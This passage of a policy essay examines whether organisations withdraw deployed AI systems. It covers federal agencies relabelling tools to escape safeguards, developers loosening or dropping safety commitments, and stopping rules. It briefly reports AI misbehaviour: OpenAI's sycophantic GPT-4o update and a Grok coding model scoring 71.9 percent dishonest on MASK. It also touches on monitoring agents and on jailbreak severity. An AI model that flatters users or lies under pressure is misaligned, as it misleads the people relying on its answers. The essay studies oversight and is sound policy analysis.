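| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Answers to all nine safety questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
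| Labor | It had complied, and had paused or ended anything that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | It had complied, and had removed uses that fell short | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no independent review |
| State | It had ended none | One high-impact pilot retired; two other uses with no information about appeals |
| General Services Administration | It had ended none | No risk ratings |
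| Energy | No reply | Two deployed uses changed to "not high-impact" |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still checking | One use changed to "not high-impact"; one deployed high-impact use still short of the requirements |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No reply | No update since the deadline |

Veterans Affairs (VA) gave the fullest account. It kept 90 of 94 uses, or 96 percent, if the four it retired or moved back were the only ones removed. That figure cannot show whether the department was too lenient, because nobody outside it knows how many of the 94 it should have stopped. Some of the 90 help doctors read colonoscopies and breast exams, and withdrawing a good tool like these could lead to deaths.

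It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the four removals, because agencies often drop AI projects anyway. MeriTalk, another government technology site, reports that the VA had already retired 72 of the 367 uses in its 2025 inventory, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the retired share for the whole government at roughly 9 percent. Those figures include projects that agencies never put into use, but they suggest that four retirements or demotions at a department of that size would not be unusual even without a safety rule.

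The Environmental Protection Agency's remaining high-impact use is the clearest breach in the table. The system was still deployed after the deadline, although the agency had not met all the requirements. The agency did not do what the rule required in that case, but keeping the system in use was not necessarily under-rejection, since a system can lack a required safeguard and still do more good than harm.

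The inventories are weak evidence. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that agencies report on themselves, that some offices are unsure what to include, and that some uses have no identifier for tracking them from year to year. NASA's unfinished entry could mean that it kept using a system without proper monitoring, or that somebody forgot to update the entry.

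### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses AI on people who may lose their liberty as a result. In an account of its inventory under the earlier memo, DHS (2024) said it exceeded government-wide standards for responsible use. Its next inventory, in January 2026, listed 51 active high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Officers had been using it since May 2025, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the impact assessment or monitoring plans and had set up no fail-safe or way to appeal.

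DHS was still using the app in April and had published no update. A long government shutdown had limited its work, which could explain a late inventory but would not excuse continued use of the app, because switching off a non-compliant system takes less work than documenting a compliant one.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that by the July update, DHS had filled in most of the safety fields for its high-impact uses. The inventory does not show whether DHS met the requirements on time and published late, or kept using systems that fell short for up to three months.

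DHS also retired four uses. ICE dropped Hurricane Score, which rated people awaiting immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE had used it since February 2019, which makes this the best example in the federal record of an agency withdrawing a system it had relied on for years. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' résumés after a few months of use. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and ICE may have dropped either tool because it worked badly, cost too much or had attracted criticism. DHS also retired a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water. If nothing replaced it, retiring it may have been more dangerous than keeping it.

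ICE moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safety information, all of which had been marked as in progress. This change is hard to classify because it was a restriction only if ICE really cut the reader back to a small trial. If officers carried on as before, the change only put the reader under weaker rules.

### Leaving the category

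An agency with a non-compliant high-impact system could repair it, stop using it, obtain a waiver, or decide that it was not high-impact after all. The duty to stop applies only to high-impact AI, so a system that loses the label stays in use without passing or failing. That makes the decision an approval, even though nobody has had to judge whether the system's benefits justify its risks.

The Energy Department relabelled two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system. Both decisions may well be right, since software that drafts emails or files documents is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The official who first applied the label may have been overcautious. But an agency saves the most work by removing the label just before a deadline, whether or not the label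 was correct.

In M-25-21, OMB presumes that some kinds of AI are high-impact, including biometric identification by police and tools for diagnosing patients. Officials who disagree in a particular case must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. Across the government, agencies rated about 430 of roughly 3,600 uses (about 12 percent) as high-impact. They exempted another 110 that OMB presumed to be high-impact, or about one in five of the combined total. The share was much higher in some departments. DHS exempted 46 of 97. The Department of Health and Human Services exempted 13 of 15, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

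Most of the exemptions rely on the words "principal basis". Suppose an AI tool scores 400 job applicants, and an official reads the top 20 files and chooses one. The official could fairly say that the score was not the principal basis for hiring that person, even though the score alone ruled out the 380 applicants whose files nobody opened. Under OMB's memo, AI can count as high-impact even when a human makes the final decision, but the memo does not specify how much influence the AI must have.

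Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the government's personnel office has since encouraged a narrow reading of "high-impact", advising that AI used to evaluate applicants generally does not qualify. The office reasons that an official who independently reviews the underlying data supplies a separate justification for the decision. That reasoning would not cover the 380 unread files. The office also complained, fairly, that some agencies treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact and so avoided useful tools.

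Some exempted systems had previously carried the stricter label. In 2024 Health and Human Services listed a tool that read reports about the safety of children released from the department's care and recommended which to deal with first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting information and checking that forms are complete, and the department exempted it on that ground. The department was right to change the label if staff had stopped using the recommendations, since that made the system safer. But if only the description changed, a tool that affects which child gets help first lost its safeguards.

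Published reasons would help outsiders tell these cases apart, but DHS did not always give them. It explained in July that one relabelled tool was only an advanced search function for visa records. It gave no reason for relabelling a mobile identity check for travellers, and it deleted the safety information it had published about that tool.

Independent reviewers have disputed some of these judgments. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact AI in its first inventory, published in March. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog within the agency, said that a pilot for flagging possibly fraudulent pandemic loans met the definition of high-impact AI. Managers had told the inspectors it did not. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraud in government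 services, so the inspector general seems to have the better argument. The agency accepted a recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

### Why the missing waivers matter

The strongest defence of leniency is that withdrawing a system would do too much damage. Agencies could make that argument through a waiver, but they hardly used the option. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found no report of an approved waiver in about 20 agency compliance plans. After the April deadline, FedScoop found one waiver in use at the Energy Department, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had also rated that tool as not high-impact, which would mean it did not need a waiver.

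Perhaps few systems were both non-compliant and hard to give up. But relabelling a system is easier than getting a waiver, which must be renewed every year and amounts to admitting that a safeguard is missing. An agency that privately kept a system because of the cost of withdrawing it would have a strong reason to relabel it. The federal record therefore contains almost no estimates of what withdrawal would have cost, so there is no way to check whether the cost was large enough to justify keeping a system.

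Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a DHS directive in force since September now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that these waivers need no independent review and never expire. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact systems.

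### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The VA's 90 documented uses do not include two chatbots that its clinicians use with patients' information. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examines both chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Staff had shared 135 sets of instructions for these tools through an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, and most of those were for writing notes on patients.

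The VA had not rated either chatbot as high-impact, so none of the required safeguards applied. Its AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and held users responsible for checking the output. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that may be false. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5 percent of the output was made up. The researchers judged that 44 percent of those errors could affect a patient's diagnosis or care if nobody corrected them.

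Ambient AI Scribe, which was still in a pilot, listens to appointments and drafts notes. The VA rated it high-impact and applied the safeguards, so it was stricter with this new tool than with the two chatbots that staff already used widely for much the same work. A bias toward systems in use would produce this pattern, but so would judging tools by their intended purpose, since the scribe is a clinical product and the chatbots are for general office work.

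The inspectors could not measure harm. The VA's safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and a search found none that mentioned AI. The lack of such reports is not reassuring, because the system had no category for AI and the department could not tell which records a chatbot had helped write. An error would have appeared under another heading, if at all.

Waiting can be sensible when continued use will show whether a system is safe, but nobody was collecting that evidence on the chatbots. Even so, the inspector general did not recommend suspending them. It asked the department to define which clinical uses were acceptable, consider using the safeguards it used for the scribe, and start tracking AI-related errors. The department agreed, at least in principle, and set a target date of April 2027, 15 months after the inspectors' first warning and a year after the deadline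 for high-impact AI.

The inspectors had not approved these tools, so they had no earlier decision to defend, but they still left the tools in use. They may have thought that doctors would lose too much time without the tools or turn to less secure chatbots. The report gives no estimate of either effect. The inspectors had also used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts, and said it was not the main basis for their decisions.

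### What developers decided

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though some expert testers had doubts about it, and later called the release the wrong decision. Three days after finishing the rollout, it began returning all users to the previous version.

This counts against the simplest form of the view that reviewers defend their own approvals. OpenAI approved the update, reversed itself almost immediately and publicly admitted the mistake, without a new decision-maker or an order from a regulator. But the evidence had also changed. Before release, OpenAI had favourable numbers and a few testers' impressions that conflicted with them. After release, it also had a great many real conversations in which anyone could see the problem.

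Reversing the update after three days also had almost no downside. OpenAI was much slower to give up GPT-4o itself, which it restored after the protests that August and kept for another six months. The contrast suggests that the downside of withdrawal strongly influenced the company. It cannot show whether OpenAI weighed that downside correctly, since OpenAI itself bore much of it.

Anthropic has published risk reports on models that people are already using. METR partly reviewed one of these reports and accepted its conclusion only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. Before the model's release, a reviewer who found the evidence inadequate could have asked the company to wait for those tests. Once a model is in use, people keep using it while the reviewer looks for the missing evidence. That probably mattered little here, since METR ended up agreeing that the risk was very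 low, but it means the model needed less evidence to stay in use than a cautious reviewer would have wanted before release.

Neither company's reports lead to a decision that an outsider can enforce. The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest case of a government forcing a developer to withdraw a model, and it lasted 18 days.

### Systems that organisations abandoned

These cases involve a few well-known organisations. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, looked more widely for AI systems that organisations had abandoned. They started with 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI controversies that anyone can contribute to. They searched for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the field that records the organisation's response, which left 143 entries. They then removed 52, mostly because the case did not involve AI or the organisation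 had only updated the system or had brought it back. Organisations had abandoned 77 of the remaining 91 systems after deployment.

Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, with discrimination and privacy each a factor in 41. Complaints from users, experts or the press contributed to about half, and legal concerns to about two in five. Poor performance was a factor in roughly a quarter, and lack of money or expertise in four.

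The database collects controversies, so a hospital that quietly dropped an inaccurate tool would not appear in it. It therefore can't show whether organisations withdraw AI only under public pressure. By contrast, the 28 respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey of people who work on AI described 12 systems that were abandoned mostly because of technical problems, limited resources and changes in what the organisation wanted. Only one of the 12 had been deployed, so the survey adds little about reviews of systems in use.

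The respondents also described five systems that their organisations had continued even though the respondents disagreed. These would be examples of under-rejection if the respondents were right, but the survey recorded only their side of each disagreement. All five decisions were also made before or during development, so they are not evidence about reviews of systems already in use.

About 4 percent of the database's entries ended in abandonment. Some of the other entries did not involve a system that anyone could withdraw, in some a repair was the right answer, and for many the database may not record the final outcome, so the figure does not mean that organisations wrongly kept the other 96 percent.

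Chappidi and Singh say that abandoned systems are likely to return. Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest. The study cannot show how often abandoned systems return, because the researchers excluded 52 of the 143 systems, including those that had returned. Fewer than 52 had returned by October 2025, since some of the excluded systems did not involve AI. Some of the remaining 91 may have returned since.

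### Testing these decisions for bias

Nobody has run a randomised experiment in which only some reviewers of an AI system learn that it is already in use. The nearest natural comparison is between the VA's strict treatment of its new scribe and its relaxed treatment of the chatbots, but this is a single comparison, and the difference has another plausible explanation.

There is slightly more evidence on whether people who did not make the original decision are stricter. The inspectors general at the VA and the Small Business Administration both thought that managers had classified AI too leniently, and METR thought that Anthropic had accepted too little evidence. All three were stricter than the original decision-makers about how to assess a system, but none called for a system to be withdrawn. They may have been right that continued use was best, or they may have hesitated for the same reasons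 as the decision-makers. An inspector general's job is also to find fault, so some disagreement was likely whatever the managers had done.

No records exist that would allow a comparison of later harm between systems approved before release and those approved afterwards. The VA could not identify any AI-related incidents among its safety reports, and the federal inventories contain no measure of harm per use.

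The most useful missing comparison is between deployed systems and unreleased ones with the same faults. Suppose that 50 unreleased tools and 50 deployed ones all lack a way to appeal, and that agencies hold back 40 of the unreleased tools but stop only 5 of the deployed ones. The agencies would be applying a lower standard to systems in use, which might or might not be justified by the losses from withdrawing them. Federal inventories could almost provide this comparison because they list both kinds of system, but OMB requires answers to the safety questions only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Agencies would also have to answer those questions for unreleased systems and estimate the losses from stopping each deployed system that falls short.

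## Whether fixing the grounds for withdrawal in advance works

Pre-commitment means deciding, before the evidence arrives, which findings will lead to which action. It only works if reviewers can't easily redefine the findings later. US federal agencies knew a year ahead that they would have to stop using high-impact AI that lacked the required safeguards, but an agency could avoid the rule by reclassifying a system.

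Setting a threshold for withdrawal in advance might correct both leniency and overreaction. A hospital can decide in January what error rate would make it switch off a triage tool, before it has a failing tool to defend. If the tool crosses that threshold in June, the manager who bought it can withdraw it under the rule without calling the purchase a mistake. The rule can also protect a sound tool after a shocking death, because one death does not justify withdrawal unless the error rate has also crossed the threshold.

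However, a strict promise to withdraw every system that does net harm would sometimes require a regulator to remove a system that it would be better to keep. In the earlier worked example, removing the system that did 1 unit of harm per period would be 5 units worse than keeping it. This case had a 40 percent chance of arising, so the promise would lead to an average loss of 2 units. The promise would be worth making only if it improved developers' behaviour by more than that, for instance by removing their reason to entrench a system before its review. A promise that allowed for the reversal cost would avoid this loss, but developers would still have a reason to entrench their systems.

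### What a usable commitment specifies

A usable commitment specifies the measure, the threshold, the action, who decides and who may change the rule. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI tool to decide which emergency patients to see first. In tests the tool rated 2 percent of urgent patients as non-urgent, and nurses working without it make that mistake 3 percent of the time. The hospitals might write:

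| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Measure | Each quarter, doctors who can't see the tool's ratings review randomly chosen records until they have found 500 urgent patients. They then count how many of the 500 the tool rated as non-urgent. |
| Threshold | More than 20 (4 percent). A quarter without a completed count is treated as a failure. |
| Action | The hospitals switch the tool off within seven days and return to triage by nurses. |
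| Who decides | Three clinicians who did not choose the tool check the count. They cannot waive the action. |
| Who may change it | The hospitals' board, in writing and with reasons. A change applies only to later quarters. |

The threshold is higher than the nurses' 3 percent because switching the tool off would also do some harm. If the tool's true error rate is still 2 percent, it will exceed the threshold by chance in fewer than 1 quarter in 500. If the true rate has risen to 6 percent, a single quarter's count has about a 97 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. Treating a missing count as a failure prevents managers from avoiding a bad result by not counting errors.

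### Experiments with stopping rules

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people less likely to put more money into a failing investment. The three that worked best were having people set minimum targets and agree to change course if they missed them, making failure less threatening, and judging people on how they made the decision instead of on how it turned out.

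Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, report that asking people to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not reduce escalation. Telling people that they would be judged on the results of their first investment increased it. A developer that rewards managers for a product's success may therefore make them more reluctant to withdraw it.

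Simonson and Staw's participants set their own targets. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested senior executives on a failing product launch and found that rules the executives wrote for themselves did little to reduce bias. Rules set for them in advance worked better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better still. No method removed the bias completely. It is unclear why the results for self-written rules differ between the two experiments. Executives may write lenient rules for themselves or feel free to reinterpret their own rules. If the result for executives carries over to AI, developers who write their own thresholds are using the less effective kind of rule.

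A stopping rule can even encourage people to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students the case of a company with a disappointing new car part. The part's market share was 25.25 percent after one year and 23.75 percent after two. Some students were told that the share had to be at least 25 percent, and others were given no minimum. Students who knew the minimum were more likely to continue with the part, although it had missed the minimum, and they thought it had done less badly. Liang suggests that the minimum became a new goal that seemed almost within reach.

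This was a classroom exercise with one case and a result chosen to fall just short. But the same thing could easily happen with a triage tool that missed 21 urgent patients when the limit was 20. The vendor would offer a small fix, and withdrawal would seem excessive. The students could continue because they still had a choice to make, whereas the clinicians in the imaginary commitment above only check the count.

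### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used stopping rules for decades. Before a large trial begins, they usually write down when an independent monitoring board will look at the interim results and how big a difference between the groups would justify stopping. The researchers running the trial and the company paying for it normally don't see those results, so the people with the most to gain from continuing can't interpret the early data to suit themselves.

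The rules have to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a drug has no effect and the board tests the data once at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 5 percent chance of an apparent effect from luck alone. With five looks as the data accumulate, each at the same level, the chance rises to about 14 percent. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires much stronger evidence early on. With five looks, the groups must differ by about 4.6 standard errors at the first look but only about 2 at the last. Someone who checks an AI system's incident figures every week without a similar correction will probably withdraw a safe system sooner or later.

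The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already prescribing widely. Two of them, encainide and flecainide, suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors assumed this would prevent deaths. In 1989 the trial's board found that 7.7 percent of patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 3.0 percent of those on a placebo, and the researchers stopped giving them despite their widespread use.

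Boards usually treat these rules as strong guidance and may also consider side effects or results from other trials. They can use judgement fairly safely because they are independent and have a randomly chosen comparison group. Most deployed AI systems have no such group, so a reviewer can more easily blame a bad result on something else.

### A bank's rule and the officers who avoided it

A rule can fail if the people it constrains also control the measure that triggers it. In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied lending at a bank that intervened when a borrower became riskier. Closer monitoring of loan officers and changes of decision-maker both reduced escalation of commitment. But some officers resisted downgrading borrowers because a downgrade would bring intervention, and they became more committed to those borrowers.

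The rule therefore helped with some loans and hid the problem in others. The loans with hidden problems may have been more dangerous, since they looked safe on paper. If a developer must restrict a model once its own staff rate it as dangerous, those staff have a similar reason to avoid that rating. This is why, in the imaginary commitment, doctors who can't see the tool's ratings produce the count.

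### xAI's honesty threshold

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of 12 companies. They all set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. These thresholds mostly govern what a company must do before releasing a model, but they are the closest thing developers have to published grounds for withdrawal.

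xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, adopted an unusually precise threshold for honesty. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model's dishonesty rate stay below 1 in 2 on MASK. This benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when pressed to lie.

A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher, writing about research by the watchdog group the Midas Project, replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on a user's behalf. Honesty also matters in coding, where a model may have to report that its own program failed a test.

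xAI had left itself some room for an exception. Under the same framework, the expected benefits of "a particular modality and/or type of release" might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. But xAI's example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might release to trusted defenders, which is a long way from a general coding assistant. The framework did not name coding models as an exception.

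The next model that Gallagher mentions, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. One such score proves nothing, though pollution readings just below the limit were a warning sign in Gujarat. xAI (2025) kept the same limit when it revised the framework in December. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported using a modified version of MASK. The change may have improved the test, but if it also made the test easier or harder, the same limit became looser or stricter.

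In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed its numerical honesty threshold without giving a reason. The company now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable". The new framework adds a full risk assessment at least once a year and lists events, such as a serious incident, that may prompt a smaller one. These changes could lead to more frequent reviews of deployed models, but outsiders can no longer check a published score against a published limit.

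xAI's provision for stopping a system already in use has never been as precise. The company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it decides that keeping it running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the risk. This names an action and a decision-maker but has no measure or numerical threshold, and "may" leaves xAI free to do nothing.

### Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's clause on rivals

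Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made a stronger promise when it began in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. If Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

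Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause, Gallagher reports. It is instead organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, fix the policy's shortcomings, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

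Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

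Karnofsky described the same pressure that led the bank's officers to avoid downgrading borrowers. This pressure is a real argument against a rule with a very severe consequence, because it can bias the measurement the rule depends on. But Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line, or replaced the pause with something less drastic.

Later changes in 2026 went partly in that direction. Anthropic's change log shows that in April the company gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. The trust can now ask for outside review of a risk report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The company also replaced one roadmap goal, which it had already met, with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the same main parts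 as version 3.0. Outsiders therefore gained some power to examine Anthropic's evidence after the company had given up its promise about how it would respond to that evidence.

OpenAI decided in advance how it could respond to pressure from rivals. Under the Preparedness Framework it adopted in April 2025, it may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Before lowering them, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

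This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because blocking help in one product prevents less harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Writing the exception down beforehand also made it easier for outsiders to notice if OpenAI went beyond it. But OpenAI judges whether its own conditions are met, and it has a commercial reason to find that they are.

In February 2026, OpenAI and two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which seemed to require safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Mowshowitz and Adler found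 the wording clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the matter before release.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the suspension of Fable 5 would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools, including weaker AI models.
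- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first two criteria, because other models could do the same things and the method was narrow. With an agreed scale, officials could have asked outside testers to check those scores during the first days of the suspension.

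The published proposal does not explain how to combine the scores, and adding them would not work. Suppose each of the four criteria is scored from 0 to 3. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, but is broad, easy to use and widely known, would score 9 out of 12. Multiplying the scores would give 0, which is more sensible.

The proposal's scale specifies a measure but no score at which a developer would withdraw a model. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak already being used to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Anthropic calls the scale a work in progress.

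### Declaring the decision rule before reading the logs

Reviewers of deployed AI often decide on changes, such as a new filter or a stricter limit on what an agent may do. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for assessing changes to AI agents before they take effect. The organisation running the agent first declares the change, how it will value a task that the change cuts short, and the decision rule, which includes a maximum level of harm and a minimum success rate. It then replays logged activity to see what the change would have done.

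The procedure also shows that an organisation needs to record when harm occurs. Suppose a monitor scored an agent's four steps for risk at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new rule that stops the agent above 0.94 would have stopped it at the third step. If the log records only that the agent did some harm, nobody can tell whether the harm came before that step, and so whether the rule would have prevented it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the timing of harm raised the upper limit they could place on a change's risk by as much as 2.5 times.

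Even with logs of 7,200 tasks, the researchers could not decide whether to adopt either of two rules that blocked a risky action and let the agent try again, because the logs contained no examples of an agent responding to a refusal. They then reran only the blocked tasks from saved copies of the system. This led to the same decisions as live testing, with half as many calls to the agent.

These results come from a controlled test environment, and the method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it expects the new rule. The method also deals with modifying an agent rather than withdrawing one, but the same lesson applies, because a threshold is useless without the records needed to tell whether a system has crossed it. The veterans' hospitals that could not trace errors to their chatbots lacked such records. A declared rule would also bind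 the organisation more firmly if it filed the rule with its insurer or auditor before anyone opened the logs.

### Whether early thresholds are too badly informed

The main objection to pre-commitment is that people set thresholds when they know least. xAI's choice of MASK as its measure is an example. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted soon after xAI published the threshold, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe. If so, a dangerous model could pass and a fairly safe one could fail. Dean Ball similarly argues that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards in legislation.

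Withdrawal rules set in advance also miss harms that nobody expected. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a list of thresholds written that month would probably have left it out. These rules therefore have to supplement general monitoring, and staying within every threshold should not count as proof that a system is safe.

But a threshold based on poor information can still do better than a well-informed reviewer who is biased. Suppose the hospitals set their limit at 4 percent and later learn that 5 percent would have been right. They will wrongly withdraw tools with error rates between 4 and 5 percent. A reviewer with no fixed limit might know that 5 percent is right and still approve tools with rates up to 8 percent. The fixed limit does less harm if many tools fall between 5 and 8 percent, but more if reviewers are only slightly lenient. Experimental results differ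 on how lenient people are. Boulding and colleagues found a strong bias toward continuing among senior executives, while one large repeat of Staw's experiment found a moderate effect of responsibility and another found none. The case for fixed rules is therefore clearest where a mistaken approval would be much worse than a mistaken withdrawal.

Hospitals can avoid some of this problem by committing to a formula instead of a fixed number. They could promise to switch the tool off if the share of urgent patients it misses is at least 1 percentage point higher than the share nurses miss. If nurses improve, the limit tightens without a new decision.

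Another option is to guide reviewers' attention without binding them. Pala and colleagues told business students that a supermarket strategy was failing and then asked how much more to invest. Students who received no help invested about €624,000 on average, compared with about €433,000 for those who received a diagram of how the main factors affected one another. A list of the factors seemed to help almost as much, though that result was less certain. Pala and colleagues worry that a fixed stopping point discourages people from working out why something is failing. But a reviewer could switch a tool off at the threshold and then diagnose the fault before deciding whether to bring it back.

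### Telling a justified revision from an escape

Thresholds may be based on poor information, so companies must be able to change them, but a company that wants to escape a threshold can call any change an improvement. Timing is the easiest thing to check. Researchers may amend a trial's plan, but an amendment is far more credible if they make it before anyone has seen the results. xAI's exception for coding models does badly by this standard, because the public learned of it in connection with a model that had failed. Anthropic changed its policy in general terms and not to excuse a named model, although outsiders can't know what its staff expected from models in development.

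The reason for a change matters too. Evidence that a test measures the wrong thing would justify changing the test even if every model passed it. The burden of obeying a rule is a weaker reason, because the company should have considered that burden when it made the promise. Kaplan's argument about competitors relies partly on this weaker reason. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic could fairly answer that it had hoped others would adopt similar rules, and that a pause by one company achieves less if the rest continue.

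A company can make an honest revision easier to recognise by applying the old and new rules side by side for a while. xAI could have published Grok 4.20's scores on both the original MASK and the modified version, so that readers could see whether the change altered the verdict. A company could also keep applying the old rule to all systems already in use until an outside reviewer had approved the new one.

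The direction of revisions is also informative when there are many of them. If companies revised thresholds only because they had learned something, and were as likely to find them too loose as too strict, then nine or more out of ten revisions would loosen the threshold by chance about 1% of the time. Mostly loosening revisions could also mean that companies deliberately set strict thresholds at first, planning to relax them as they learned more. Companies could show this by stating, when they set a threshold, what evidence would lead them to relax it.

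## Whether approvals that expire work

A threshold for withdrawal has no effect if nobody measures the system or acts on the result. Under a sunset clause, permission to use the system ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so the system stops if the reviewer does nothing.

Under an open-ended permission, anyone who wants a system withdrawn has to gather the evidence and persuade the reviewer to act. A sunset clause also shifts that work to whoever wants to keep the system, usually the developer or the organisation using it, which has most of the evidence. A developer that withholds data then risks losing its permission instead of gaining time.

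However, expiry might make reviewers who do reach a decision slightly more inclined to renew. Feldman and Wong found in experiments that people who had just received bad news were more willing to proceed when proceeding required an action. Renewing a permission requires an action, whereas letting it lapse doesn't. The expiry clause should therefore help most with systems that reviewers never get round to judging.

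### What the default changes

Suppose 100 AI systems are in use and 10 are unsafe. Before the deadline, reviewers review 60 systems, including 6 of the unsafe ones. They catch 80 percent of those 6, or 4.8 on average, and never reject a safe system.

| What happens to systems nobody reviewed | Unsafe systems still in use | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| They continue | 5.2 | 0 |
| They expire | 1.2 | 36 |

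The whole difference comes from the 40 systems that nobody reviewed. Expiry stops 4 more unsafe systems, but also 36 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if stopping an unsafe system prevents, on average, more than nine times as much harm as stopping a safe one causes. This could easily be true of a tool that decides which patients to see first, but probably not of one that summarises meetings.

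More reviewers would reduce the disruption. If they reached 90 systems, including 9 of the 10 unsafe ones, expiry would stop only 9 safe systems and the remaining unsafe one. Choosing well which systems to review first would weaken the case for expiry. If reviewers reached 60 systems, including 9 of the 10 unsafe ones, expiry would stop 39 safe systems to catch the remaining unsafe one.

A deadline can also make reviews worse. If reviewers rushed through all 100 systems and caught only 40 percent of the unsafe ones, 6 unsafe systems would stay in use, more than the 5.2 left by careful reviewers with no deadline.

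### State agencies with an end date

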